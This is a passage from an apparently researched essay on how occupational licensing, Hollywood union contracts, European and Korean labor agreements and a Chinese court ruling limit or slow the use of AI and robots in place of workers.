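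The Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than when Hinton made the prediction, *The New York Times* reported. That September, Deena Mousa wrote in *Works in Progress* that American radiology residency programs had offered a record 1,208 places that year and that radiologists' average pay had reached $520,000. At least four things besides licensing were keeping radiologists employed.

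Demand is one factor in how many radiologists a hospital needs. A study at three Vancouver hospitals found that radiologists spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved the time they spent on that, it would free 18% of their time, and the same staff could handle about 22% more work. A hospital whose workload grew by that much would need as many radiologists as before.

The tools also had limits. Most looked for one problem, such as bleeding in the brain, and many did worse outside the hospitals where their developers had trained them. Alice Yu, Bahram Mohajer and John Eng reviewed 86 radiology algorithms in 2022 and found that 81% of the 86 were less accurate on outside data, including 24% of the 86 that were substantially less accurate. General-purpose AI has improved greatly since then, so these limits will probably be the first obstacle to disappear.

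Payment rules favor AI that speeds up a radiologist over AI that replaces one. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, pays one fee for taking a scan and another for the physician's interpretation. A practice whose radiologists read twice as many scans with AI can bill for twice as many interpretations, while a practice without radiologists would usually be unable to bill for them at all.

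Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 56% if the radiologist had not used AI. A radiologist may therefore hesitate to use the software or to overrule it. Hospitals have a different reason to keep radiologists, because insurers already cover radiologists' mistakes and may not cover the software's.

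The history of one eye test suggests what happens without these obstacles. In 2018 the FDA cleared IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist reading them. In its main trial it detected 87% of cases and correctly gave a negative result for 91% of patients without the disease. Its developer accepted liability for the diagnosis, and from 2021 doctors' offices could bill for it under a dedicated code. State licensing laws did not stop it. Yet Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 insurance claims for the test by mid-2023, although the United States has more than 30 million people with diabetes. Clinics still have to buy a camera and change their routines to use the test.

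Licensing has probably mattered less to radiologists so far than demand and the narrowness of the tools, but it will matter more once AI can read a whole scan reliably. Breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, suggests how. In a trial of more than 105,000 women that Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, AI directed most scans to a single reader and only the riskiest to two. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and the AI-supported group had 29% more cancers detected, but at least one radiologist still read every scan. Licensing can keep that remaining reader in place even after there is no longer an economic reason to have one.

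### Robotaxis, city by city

The effect of licensing is easier to isolate in taxi driving than in medicine, where the work, the tools and the payment rules all vary. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, uses similar cars and software everywhere, but laws on driverless cars differ by state and sometimes by city.

| Place | What happened |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020 |
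| San Francisco | State regulators approved round-the-clock paid service in August 2023, over the city's objections |
| Austin | Waymo began public rides through Uber in March 2025; a 2017 Texas law prevents cities from regulating driverless cars |
| New York | In August 2025 the city let Waymo test up to eight cars with a specialist at the wheel; in February 2026 the governor withdrew a plan to allow paid service elsewhere in the state |
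| Boston | Waymo mapped streets with human drivers in 2025; councilors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every car |

In Boston, the Teamsters union packed a council hearing in July 2025 and backed a proposed requirement for a human operator, which would have removed most of the reason to run a robotaxi. The proposal also called for a study of job effects before any service could begin. In New York, the Taxi Workers Alliance opposed the governor's robotaxi plan, and the governor dropped it for lack of support in the legislature. In early 2026 neither city had a driverless service, while Waymo provided about 400,000 rides a week elsewhere.

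Snow and old street plans explain some of this. But Waymo applied to test in New York and lobbied for a change in the law, so it evidently thought it could operate there. Drivers in Austin had much less chance to stop Waymo, because their city council had no power to refuse. A union with influence in city hall can defend a local permit rule only if the state leaves the decision to the city.

The authority that grants permission can also withdraw it. In October 2023 a car operated by Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had already hit, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Waymo kept its permits, and its service grew.

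### Whom does a license protect?

Economists have long disagreed about why licensing exists. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1963 that patients can't judge medical care for themselves, which gives society a reason to guarantee a minimum standard. Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that licensing lets a profession limit its numbers and raise its pay. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger (2013) found that American workers who needed a license earned about 18% more than similar workers who didn't, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether customers got better work for the money.

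The two accounts lead to different expectations about AI. If a licensing rule exists to protect the public, legislators should relax it once AI proves as safe as a person, and tighten it again after a serious accident. If it exists to protect incumbents, good safety data will change little, and the rule will last as long as the profession has enough political influence to keep it.

The Illinois licensing department's announcement, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025), presented the law as protection for both patients and the jobs of thousands of providers. The National Association of Social Workers played a key role in advancing the bill, according to Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots*. The law contains no test that an AI therapist could pass, so better evidence would not lift the ban without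 a new vote. Tech Policy Press (2026) finds that both Democratic and Republican states are passing laws on AI in mental health and professional licensing, which makes early repeal less likely.

Utah's pilots fit the public-protection account better because they make each reduction in oversight depend on evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes bills to license AI medical services, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' economic fears. But Alan Smith, who heads Utah's medical board, objects that a patient on blood thinners may develop an ulcer between refills, which would make the drug dangerous. This medical concern could be valid even if Smith also wants to protect doctors' income.

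Professions also compete with one another for reserved work. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the argument that pharmacists should have at least as much authority to renew prescriptions as Doctronic's AI, since a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure and the AI can't. Letting AI do work reserved for one profession may therefore expose that profession to competition from other professions as well as from AI.

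A license protects the people who hold it, and they don't always want more colleagues, so their interests don't always lead them to oppose AI. Doctors who own a practice may oppose a chatbot that takes their patients but welcome one that lets them treat three times as many. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two of the state's major health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the experiment.

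### One license, many more signatures

Firms usually get around licensing by keeping license-holders and having each one cover more work. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz expects AI to let doctors manage thousands more patients. In Banerjee and Singh's model, firms using AI similarly have fewer layers of management and more work under each manager.

Doctronic's figures allow a rough estimate of how many requests one doctor could cover. Suppose a doctor takes five minutes to review a request, and so can review 24,000 in a 2,000-hour year. For every 100 requests, the AI recommends 72 renewals and refers 28 to a doctor. In the company's planned second phase, doctors would check only a 10% sample of the renewals, so they would review 7.2 renewals and the 28 referrals, or about 35 of every 100 requests. One doctor could then cover about 68,000 requests a year, nearly three times as many as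 when doctors review every request.

The referrals now take up most of the doctor's time. Reviewers considered 31% of them overly cautious, and Oskowitz has said that the company can tune the system to approve more. If the system stopped referring those cases, doctors would review about 27 of every 100 requests, and one doctor could cover almost 88,000. The state would then need fewer than a third as many doctors for this work, without any change to the licensing law.

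Robotaxi companies have moved much further from one person per car. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The assistants advise the software when it gets stuck and don't normally drive.

Professional discipline sets some limit on how much work a license-holder can sign without checking it properly, though it may act late. In May 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission shut down the audit firm BF Borgers, which it accused of ignoring auditing standards in work behind more than 1,500 company filings. The firm and its owner paid $14 million and accepted a permanent ban from auditing public companies. The filings went back to January 2021, so investors had relied on the signatures for more than three years. AI would make such a firm harder to detect, because it could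 produce complete and plausible working papers for every audit.

A regulator could instead limit the volume of work under each license. California, for example, long allowed a doctor to supervise no more than four physician assistants at a time. If a state capped AI renewals at 40,000 a year per doctor, a million requests a year would require 25 doctors. Reviewing every request would require about 42, and the more permissive version of Doctronic's system would require 12. The cap would keep more doctors involved than the software requires, but each would still have to decide how carefully to review the renewals.

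## What did the Hollywood agreements restrict?

Nobody needs a license to write a screenplay or act in a film, so American writers and actors rely on collective agreements to limit AI. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiate them with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the major studios and streaming services.

The writers' and actors' unions both went on strike in 2023, the first time they had done so together since 1960. The writers stopped work on May 2 and could return on September 27, 148 days later (DLA Piper, 2023). The actors walked out on July 14 and stayed out for 118 days, according to SAG-AFTRA's message to its members. Both unions wanted more money from streaming, but Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA* describes AI as a major factor in the writers' strike. The studios' refusal to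 write rules for a technology they had barely used helped prolong both disputes.

### An AI draft saves the studio no fee

Under Article 72 of the writers' 2023 contract (WGA, 2023), AI is not a person, so it is not a "writer" and nothing it produces is "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts and stories that earn writers their fees and credits.

Studios pay much less for rewriting a screenplay than for writing one, so without Article 72, a studio could have had AI produce a poor screenplay and hired a writer to fix it at the rewrite rate. Under the contract, a studio that gives a writer an unpublished AI screenplay must pay at least the full minimum for a screenplay, plus the extra sum due when a studio supplies no material to work from. The AI draft also doesn't count as source material when the union decides the credits, and it can't disqualify the writer from "separated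 rights", the rights that the author of an original story keeps, such as payment for sequels.

Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for a first draft and $35,000 for a rewrite (both figures are invented). Without the clause, it could pay a writer the rewrite fee to revise an AI draft, saving $65,000. The clause removes that saving by requiring the studio to pay the writer the first-draft fee. A second writer who revises the first writer's version gets only the rewrite fee, because that version is a human script. The clause covers only unpublished AI material, and the studios promised not to publish any in order to evade it.

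Under Article 72, a company may not require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write scripts, though it can require the use of plagiarism-checking software. Writers may use AI if the company consents, and the result counts as their own literary material. The article therefore does more to protect writers' fees than to keep the writing human, since a writer who leaves most of a draft to AI with the company's consent earns as much as one who writes it all. It also doesn't require a studio to hire three writers if AI lets one do the work of three.

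A separate staffing rule probably does more to protect those jobs. On many television series, the studio must employ two writers besides the showrunner during production, regardless of what software is used. According to the WGA's summary of the 2026 deal, this requirement will extend to some more streaming and pay-TV series from January 2027.

Companies must also tell writers, but not audiences, when the material they give writers to build a script on came from AI. The WGA's guide for members, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the duty more broadly, as covering any material that incorporates AI output. Article 72 doesn't mention AI transcription, but the guide advises writers to refuse it in pitch meetings because a transcript amounts to written work that the company hasn't paid for.

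Article 72 limits how studios can hand writers' tasks to AI, but not how they hand over executives' decisions. Its definition of generative AI excludes systems "programmed to perform operational and analytical functions", so a studio can let software assess submitted scripts, forecast audiences and recommend which series to cancel. The companies in Critch's story end up handing over decisions like these.

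The writers' agreement also doesn't settle whether anyone may train AI on scripts. Perkins Coie notes that the union and its members only reserved the right to argue that such training breaks the agreement or the law. Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so writers depend on them to object. In December 2024 the WGA wrote to the heads of seven entertainment companies, including Disney and Netflix, asking them to stop what it called the theft of writers' work by AI companies.

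### Replicas and synthetic performers

AI can replace an actor with a digital copy of that actor or with an invented performer. The actors' 2023 contract is much stricter about copies (SAG-AFTRA, 2023).

A digital replica reproduces a real performer's voice or likeness. A producer needs the performer's consent to make one and, for most new scenes, to use it. Consent to use it requires a reasonably specific description of the use. If the replica appears in scenes that the performer would otherwise have acted in, the performer earns a day's pay for each day the work would have taken. The producer estimates the days in good faith. Using the replica in a different film requires new consent and a separate negotiation.

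These rules have several exceptions. The producer owes nothing extra if the actor's fee would have covered those days anyway, or if the actor works for a high flat fee. It can alter a performance without consent as long as the result remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". If the producer makes a replica without employing the actor, it may not need consent for some uses, including satire and biographical drama. Producers can't use replicas of extras to avoid hiring the number the contract covers for a scene, but they can enlarge the crowd digitally beyond that number.

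A synthetic performer is a digital character that looks like a human actor, but not an identifiable one, and isn't voiced by a human. In 2023 the producers agreed only to notify the union and bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any" before giving such a character a human role. A producer that bargained in good faith could still go ahead without reaching an agreement. If it broke the rule, an arbitrator could award money but couldn't stop the film.

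Screen Daily reported that the actor and filmmaker Justine Bateman attacked SAG-AFTRA for approving the use of synthetic performers and digital doubles in place of human performances. Union members ratified the contract with 78.33% in favor on a turnout of 38.15%, according to SAG-AFTRA (2023). The writers had approved theirs by 8,435 votes to 90.

### The 2026 renewals

Both unions reached new agreements in 2026 without a strike, and both accepted four-year terms instead of the usual three. The writers' contract runs from May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030. It keeps all of Article 72 and makes one substantive addition. The contract text (WGA, 2026) requires a company to notify the union when it licenses scripts for AI training and, if the union asks, to meet to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any".

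Even this clause applies only when the company receives payment, the buyer is unaffiliated, and the AI system will be commercially available to the public. In September 2024 the studio Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a custom model on its film and television library, for Lionsgate's own use. A similar deal today would seem to fall outside the clause, because the public couldn't buy access to the model.

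The writers had more urgent concerns than AI. Their health fund was running short of money as costs rose and jobs disappeared, and the companies agreed to contribute a projected $280 million more. The WGA (2026) announced that members approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38%. It did not report turnout, but the votes cast were a little over half the number in 2023.

The actors' contract runs from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030, and changes more. The fullest public account of its AI terms is a summary for talent agents, the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Its main changes on replicas are these:

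| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan | Protection uncertain | Same protection as a scanned replica |
| Altering a performance "as scripted" | Didn't specify which script | Only a script the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene |
| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that begin shooting from July 1, 2027 |
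| Replica that the producer didn't make | Consent needed; pay fully negotiable | A day's minimum pay, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where an actor would earn them |
| Replicas during a strike | No specific ban | Banned if the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Transferring a replica to another company | No specific rule | The original producer remains responsible unless the union approves the new owner |

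The producers now accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and state that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must also notify the union and bargain on a strict schedule. The union can take violations of these commitments to arbitration, and damages may exceed what a human actor would have earned. On AI training, the actors got the same notice and discussion as the writers.

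The union had originally wanted a "Tilly tax," named after the AI character Tilly Norwood, which would have required a production using a synthetic performer to pay into a fund what it would have paid a union member for the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*) that the AMPTP would not consider the tax because the studios still saw such performers as hypothetical.

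Members ratified the 2026 contract with 91.4% in favor, Screen Daily reports, but turnout was only 19.25%, according to Martin Cid Magazine. About 18% of eligible members therefore voted for it, compared with 30% for the 2023 contract, which passed by a much smaller margin. Low turnout could mean that most members were content, or that many no longer had enough work to care.

### Have the terms changed what studios do?

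It is hard for outsiders to tell what the agreements have restricted in practice. The companies agreed in 2023 to meet each union at least twice a year, on request, to discuss how they use generative AI, but these discussions can be confidential. Labor arbitration is also usually private, so a settled complaint may never become public.

Most of the AI use that studios have disclosed has involved work done by people other than writers and actors. In July 2025 Netflix said it had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in the Argentine series *El Eternauta*. Its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said the sequence took a tenth of the time that conventional visual effects would have taken. The time was saved on the work of effects artists, whom neither agreement was written to protect.

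One would expect that pattern if the agreements had diverted AI away from writing and acting, but also if AI video was simply better at showing collapsing buildings than sustained performances. The studio sources called synthetic performers hypothetical in May 2026, so the 2023 rules on them had hardly been tested.

Copyright gives studios another reason to keep human writers. The U.S. Copyright Office doesn't register AI-written material without sufficient human authorship, and in 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the requirement for a human author. A studio that filmed a purely AI-written script might be unable to stop others from copying the script. Article 72 expressly lets companies reject a writer's use of AI for this reason. If studios have kept writers partly to secure their copyrights, copyright law deserves some of the credit given to the strike.

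Employment figures don't settle the matter either. The WGA's western branch counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42% fewer than in the season before. But the strike took up much of that season, and the streaming services were already cutting back. The television network FX counted 516 scripted series for American adults in 2023, down from a record 599 in 2022. That decline came too early and was too steep for AI-written scripts to explain much of it.

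The contraction weakens the unions' bargaining position. A strike costs a studio less when it is already making fewer programs, and members who have been out of work are less able to go without pay. The actors won a first-year raise of 7% after the 2023 strike and 3% in 2026, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports. High inflation before the earlier deal explains part of the difference.

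### Tilly Norwood and other work outside the agreements

A collective agreement binds only the employers that sign it. The WGA's 2026 list includes hundreds of production companies, but many others make films, series and online video without a union contract.

Tilly Norwood came from one of these. Eline Van der Velden, a Dutch actor and producer who runs the London company Particle6, presented the character at an industry event in Zurich in September 2025 and said that talent agents were interested. SAG-AFTRA replied that Tilly Norwood was not an actor but a computer-generated character, trained on the work of professional performers without their permission or payment. It reminded producers bound by its contract that they had to give notice and bargain before using such a character. It had no contract that let it demand the same of Particle6.

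Unions normally put pressure on outside producers by telling members not to work for them. After the 2023 strike, SAG-AFTRA advised members to take on-camera and voice work only under a union contract. This pressure works because producers who want experienced actors have to sign, so it is much less effective against a producer whose film has no actors.

The agreements also mostly do not cover foreign productions, even when an American company pays for them. *El Eternauta* is an Argentine series with an Argentine cast, and a streaming service can commission many more programs under local contracts.

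Online video may be the larger gap. "Vertical" dramas, made for phones in episodes of a minute or two, have small budgets and tight schedules, which gives their producers a strong reason to try AI. The actors' 2026 contract covers these dramas rather weakly. If a studio in the AMPTP starts making them on more than an experimental basis, the union may ask for talks about terms. If the talks fail, it may publish recommendations for actors to consider when they negotiate for themselves. Until then, the dramas fall under an existing new media agreement, with negotiable pay and without many of the usual terms.

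### A ban or a price?

According to Fortune (2026), Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, argues that bargaining has regulated AI faster and more effectively than anything else. He has a good case on speed, since the actors' rules on digital replicas took effect about three months after members ratified the contract in December 2023, before most of the AI laws described earlier.

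The union's leaders expect the new terms to keep AI actors to a minimum, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Their best argument is that a synthetic performer must add significant value over a digital replica of a real actor as well as over the actor in person. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that synthetic performers and replicas can do almost the same things, so a producer who says a stunt is too dangerous for a human will have to explain why a replica wouldn't do. Using a replica requires the actor's consent and normally means paying the actor. Crabtree-Ireland expects a dispute to take about a month, an expensive delay for a production that has already booked its stages and crew.

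RedShark News (2026) reports that critics within the union consider the "significant additional value" test too vague. TheWrap's sources say that the two sides never agreed on a definition. The obvious dispute is whether a lower cost counts as added value. The union can argue that it benefits the producer and adds nothing to the film. A producer could reply that the money saved on a minor role paid for a better battle scene, or that the film would not exist without the savings.

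Crabtree-Ireland sees the vagueness as useful because a company that can't predict an arbitrator's decision takes a risk by using a synthetic performer. But as with the managers in Lee and colleagues' study, the deterrent will probably fade once producers learn from a few rulings which uses are safe and roughly what the others cost.

Whether the terms deter a producer depends on how its savings compare with the damages it expects to pay. Suppose a role would pay an actor $100,000, a synthetic performer costs $10,000, and the union wins half of its arbitrations (all invented figures). If damages equal the actor's pay, the producer expects to lose $50,000 and save $90,000, so it uses the synthetic performer. If arbitrators award three times the pay, the expected loss rises to $150,000 and the producer hires the actor. Allowing damages above the actor's wages therefore improves on the 2023 terms,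 although nobody yet knows whether arbitrators will award them.

A producer that uses AI to generate a whole film saves more than the actors' pay. SAG-AFTRA told its members in 2023 that without actors there would be no need for sets, costumes, cameras or lights. Suppose a film costs $10 million to shoot, including $1 million for the cast, and AI could generate it for $2 million. Even if the producer lost every arbitration and paid three times the cast's wages, it would owe $3 million and still be $5 million better off. Damages based on an actor's pay can protect a single role in a conventional film, but to deter a fully generated one they would also have to reflect the producer's other savings.

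The unions will probably next be able to strike over new demands when their contracts expire in 2030. The ban on using strikers' replicas is meant to keep the threat of a strike effective, since a studio that could keep filming with copies of its cast would have little to fear from a walkout. The ban doesn't mention synthetic performers, and it may also be hard to enforce during a strike. A strike over a new contract usually begins after the old one ends, and in 2023 SAG-AFTRA warned members that it couldn't take claims to arbitration if they arose after the old contract had ended.

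## Where else have workers slowed the handover?

The Hollywood unions bargain with nearly every large studio, and few other unions have that reach. In 2024 only 5.9% of American private-sector employees belonged to a union, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The share was around 12% in Britain and 10% in South Korea. Membership understates unions' influence in parts of Europe. In France, collective agreements cover nearly all employees, although fewer than one in ten in the private sector has joined a union. But a typical American claims adjuster or programmer has no union contract that could restrict AI.

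Even where unions have contracts, most of the contracts don't mention AI. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025) describes a survey of European service-sector unions in which 20% had an agreement that addressed AI and 42% were discussing the subject with employers. The survey, published by the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, had 90 responses, of which 69% reported no such agreement and 11% didn't know. These are shares of unions, so they don't show how many workers have any protection. Spanish statistics are based on agreements instead, and only 110 of 1,773 agreements in 2023, about 6%, regulated new technology of any kind.

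Part of the problem is that many unions lack the knowledge or capacity to negotiate over algorithms, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (Euronews, 2025). For example, a union that doesn't know how an employer's scheduling software works will struggle to write a clause about it.

### From notice to veto

The terms that unions have won vary enormously in strength.

| Term | Example | What the employer can still do |
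|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hyundai promises to share its progress on new technology | Introduce the technology anyway |
| Consultation | Film companies in British Columbia must consult the crews' union before deploying an AI tool | Deploy it after listening |
| Retraining | Some Spanish agreements provide training for workers who must adapt to AI | Hand over the old work |
| No layoffs | Some Spanish agreements include job guarantees | Leave posts empty when people quit or retire |
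| Veto | Ports on the American East and Gulf Coasts may not use fully automated equipment | Automate partly, on terms the union accepts |

Most of these terms concern workers' tasks, but a Danish agreement also covers managers' decisions. Eurofound describes how Hilfr, a platform for booking cleaners, accepted full responsibility for algorithmic decisions such as who gets which job. Hilfr can still use software to manage its cleaners, but it must explain those decisions, and cleaners can challenge them through Denmark's system for labor disputes.

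Even a fairly weak clause can be useful if the union enforces it. The news company Politico had agreed to give its journalists' union 60 days' notice, and a chance to bargain, before introducing AI that materially affected their work. It had also agreed to human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. Politico then published live AI summaries of political events in 2024 and later offered subscribers a tool that wrote policy reports. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the agreement with both products. But a publisher that gives notice, bargains in good faith and assigns an editor could presumably launch much the same products, so the clause mainly delays automation.

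A union can also check whether the AI does the work. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal and said that calls were increasing, with managers answering phones and staff working overtime. In August the bank apologized, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the workers stay. This is one of the clearest reversals of AI job cuts, but the union won because the bot had not reduced the workload, and it would have had a much weaker case if the bot had worked.

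### Employers who won't discuss it

In Canada, several employers have refused to include terms on AI in their union contracts. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) describes talks at the British Columbia Institute of Technology, where a union with 1,800 members asked for a joint committee, disclosure of AI surveillance, and human review of any hiring or disciplinary decision made by AI. A vice-president of the institute replied that AI changes too quickly for the two sides to agree on wording. The union dropped the proposals because AI was not a priority in that round. A representative of the province's teachers said their employer wouldn't even discuss a committee.

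The speed of change is a reason to make contract terms on AI flexible, but not a very good reason to leave them out. The province's film crews have a contract that defines generative AI, requires consultation and protects employees from liability if a tool they were told to use violates copyright. Its definitions go back to deals made in 2023, and the crews' representative told Phan Nay that the language needs an overhaul but still holds up.

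Hospital workers in Ontario made a smaller demand, for notice whenever a hospital expected to use AI, and also lost. They generally can't strike, so arbitrators settle their contracts when talks fail. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) covers an August award for 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals. The arbitrators refused the union's demand because they considered the contract's existing article on technological change broad enough to cover AI. That reasoning may help the union later, since a hospital will find it hard to argue that AI falls outside the article.

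Kaiser Permanente, a large American healthcare company, took nearly the opposite approach. In 2025 it negotiated a deal with unions representing 62,000 nurses, technicians and other workers. According to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*, the deal gives workers a say at every stage, from choosing which problems AI should solve to designing the tools and training staff. A small group of senior people sets the overall strategy, and thousands of teams in wards and clinics suggest uses for AI.

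Consultation on this scale takes time, but it may speed up the handover later. Researchers who studied the negotiations found that front-line workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew personally reassured them about it. Kaiser therefore gets some help with adoption in return for sharing control. Whether workers gain as much depends on how often they use their new influence to reject a tool.

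### Not a single robot

The union at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, has publicly demanded a veto over robots in the workplace. In January 2026 Hyundai presented the production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. The company plans to make 30,000 humanoid robots a year by 2028, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026). The first would start work in 2028 at its plant in Georgia, in the United States. On January 22 the union warned in an internal letter that "not a single robot" would enter the workplace without a labor-management agreement, according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026).

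The union also explained why management would want the robots. It calculated that covering one position around the clock takes three workers, who together cost 300 million won a year, whereas a robot costs only its upkeep after the initial purchase (김, 2026, *현대차 노조, 아틀라스 제동…“노사 합의 없인 1대도 안돼”*). The Korea Times (2026) gives an upkeep estimate of up to 14 million won a year, less than 5% of the three workers' wages. This comparison leaves out the robot's price and assumes that one robot can do everything the three workers did.

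The union also complained about Hyundai's expansion of its Georgia plant, which it blamed for a shortage of work at two Korean factories. Hyundai planned to raise the plant's capacity from under 100,000 vehicles a year to more than 500,000 by 2028. The union's position on robots was less absolute than the letter suggested. 이 (2026), in *민주노총 “현대차 아틀라스, 무조건 반대는 아니다…충분한 숙의 필요*, reports that in February the head of the union's national confederation said the aim was proper deliberation, not holding back technology.

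In June more than 86% of the Hyundai Motor union's roughly 40,000 members voted to authorize a strike. Their demands included a guarantee of jobs and working conditions in connection with AI, and a bonus equal to 30% of the previous year's net profit (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). Workers began partial strikes in July. On August 21 they stopped work for a full eight-hour day, the union's first full strike in a decade.

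Each worker struck for a total of 60 hours, which disrupted the two-shift production lines for 120 hours. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* cites industry estimates of about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion) in sales lost. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* puts the lost sales at just over 1 trillion won. Both figures measure revenue rather than profit, and Hyundai can recover part of it by building the cars later.

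### Were the strikes about robots?

Some journalists, including Yoo (2026) in *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*, presented the July stoppage at Hyundai Motor as a revolt against the humanoid robot Atlas. Hyundai denied this, telling Ars Technica that the demands concerned pay, bonuses and the retirement age (*Hyundai claims humanoid robot plan is not part of talks*, 2026).

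Hyundai had a reason to play down a conflict over robots, because investors had driven up its share price over its robotics plans. Lee's list of demands shows that AI was part of the dispute, but pay probably mattered more. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, the country's big chipmakers, had just agreed to record bonuses, and The Korea Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Union Reach Tentative Wage Agreement After 111 Days* (2026) describes how this raised expectations in other industries. 财联社's *人形机器人进厂打工遭“排挤” 现代汽车工人计划罢工抗议* (2026) quotes a Korean professor of automotive engineering who made the same connection. 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) does not include robots in its list of the issues that had held up a deal.

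The settlement supports the same conclusion. The union estimated its value at 40.84 million won ($29,500) per member, including a rise in basic pay, bonuses and company shares. On AI, Hyundai agreed to share information about new technology and to discuss employment when it introduces new businesses, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026). This gave the union a right to be informed and consulted in place of January's veto. Both sides accepted that robotics was essential to the company's future. Members approved the deal on August 31 with 61.55% of the vote.

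Hyundai also promised to hire 500 production workers in 2027 and 2028. In *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, 권 and 황 (2026) interpret this as a trade in which the company got automation and the union got jobs. That interpretation seems generous to the company. More than 2,000 production workers retire each year, so the workforce could shrink by more than 3,500 over two years without layoffs. The promise to raise the retirement age if the law changes may save more jobs than the hiring, since it would slow departures.

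No robot was due to start work in Korea in 2026, so the union had little to block yet. It may have a stronger case for striking when the robots arrive, because a Korean law in force since March 2026 also allows strikes over management decisions that affect working conditions. But by then Hyundai will have tested the robots in Georgia, where the Korean union has no say.

American car workers have also had trouble slowing the handover. Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* (2026) reports that General Motors installed about 50 robot arms at a Detroit plant while 1,300 people were still out of work after a supposedly temporary layoff. Their union objected, but only after the robots were installed.

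### Why dockworkers got a veto

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf Coasts have the kind of veto Hyundai's union wanted. The International Longshoremen's Association struck for three days in October 2024, and its current contract runs until September 2030. The contract prohibits fully automated terminals and equipment that works without human involvement. Employers may add semi-automated cranes but must provide a job for each one.

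Geography probably explains much of the difference. Hyundai can introduce its robots in another country and ship the cars. A terminal that unloads goods for New York has to be near New York, and the same contract applies at ports from Maine to Texas. Taxi drivers who want to stop robotaxis have a similar advantage where cities control the permits. An insurer is in a position much closer to Hyundai's, since software can process a claim from anywhere.

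The dockworkers also won a 62% raise over six years. Because their work will cost more, employers will have more to gain from automating it when the ban comes up for renewal in 2030.

### Dismissal in Hangzhou

Labor law can protect workers who have neither a strong union nor a strategic location. In April 2026 a court in Hangzhou, a center of China's technology industry, published its ruling in favor of a worker identified only as Zhou. Zhou earned 25,000 yuan ($3,655) a month checking the accuracy of AI models' answers to users. When the company automated the checking, it offered Zhou a lower position at 15,000 yuan. Zhou refused, and the company ended the contract.

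Chinese law limits the reasons for which an employer can dismiss someone. One is an "objective major change" in circumstances that makes it impossible to continue the contract. The company argued that AI had disrupted the job and reduced its need for staff. According to Pak's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026), the court found that the firm was not shrinking or in difficulty and that the contract could have continued. Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) explains that the judges regarded adopting AI as the company's own strategic choice, not an outside event. They also found the 40% pay cut unreasonable and suggested that employers retrain such workers or offer them a reasonable transfer.

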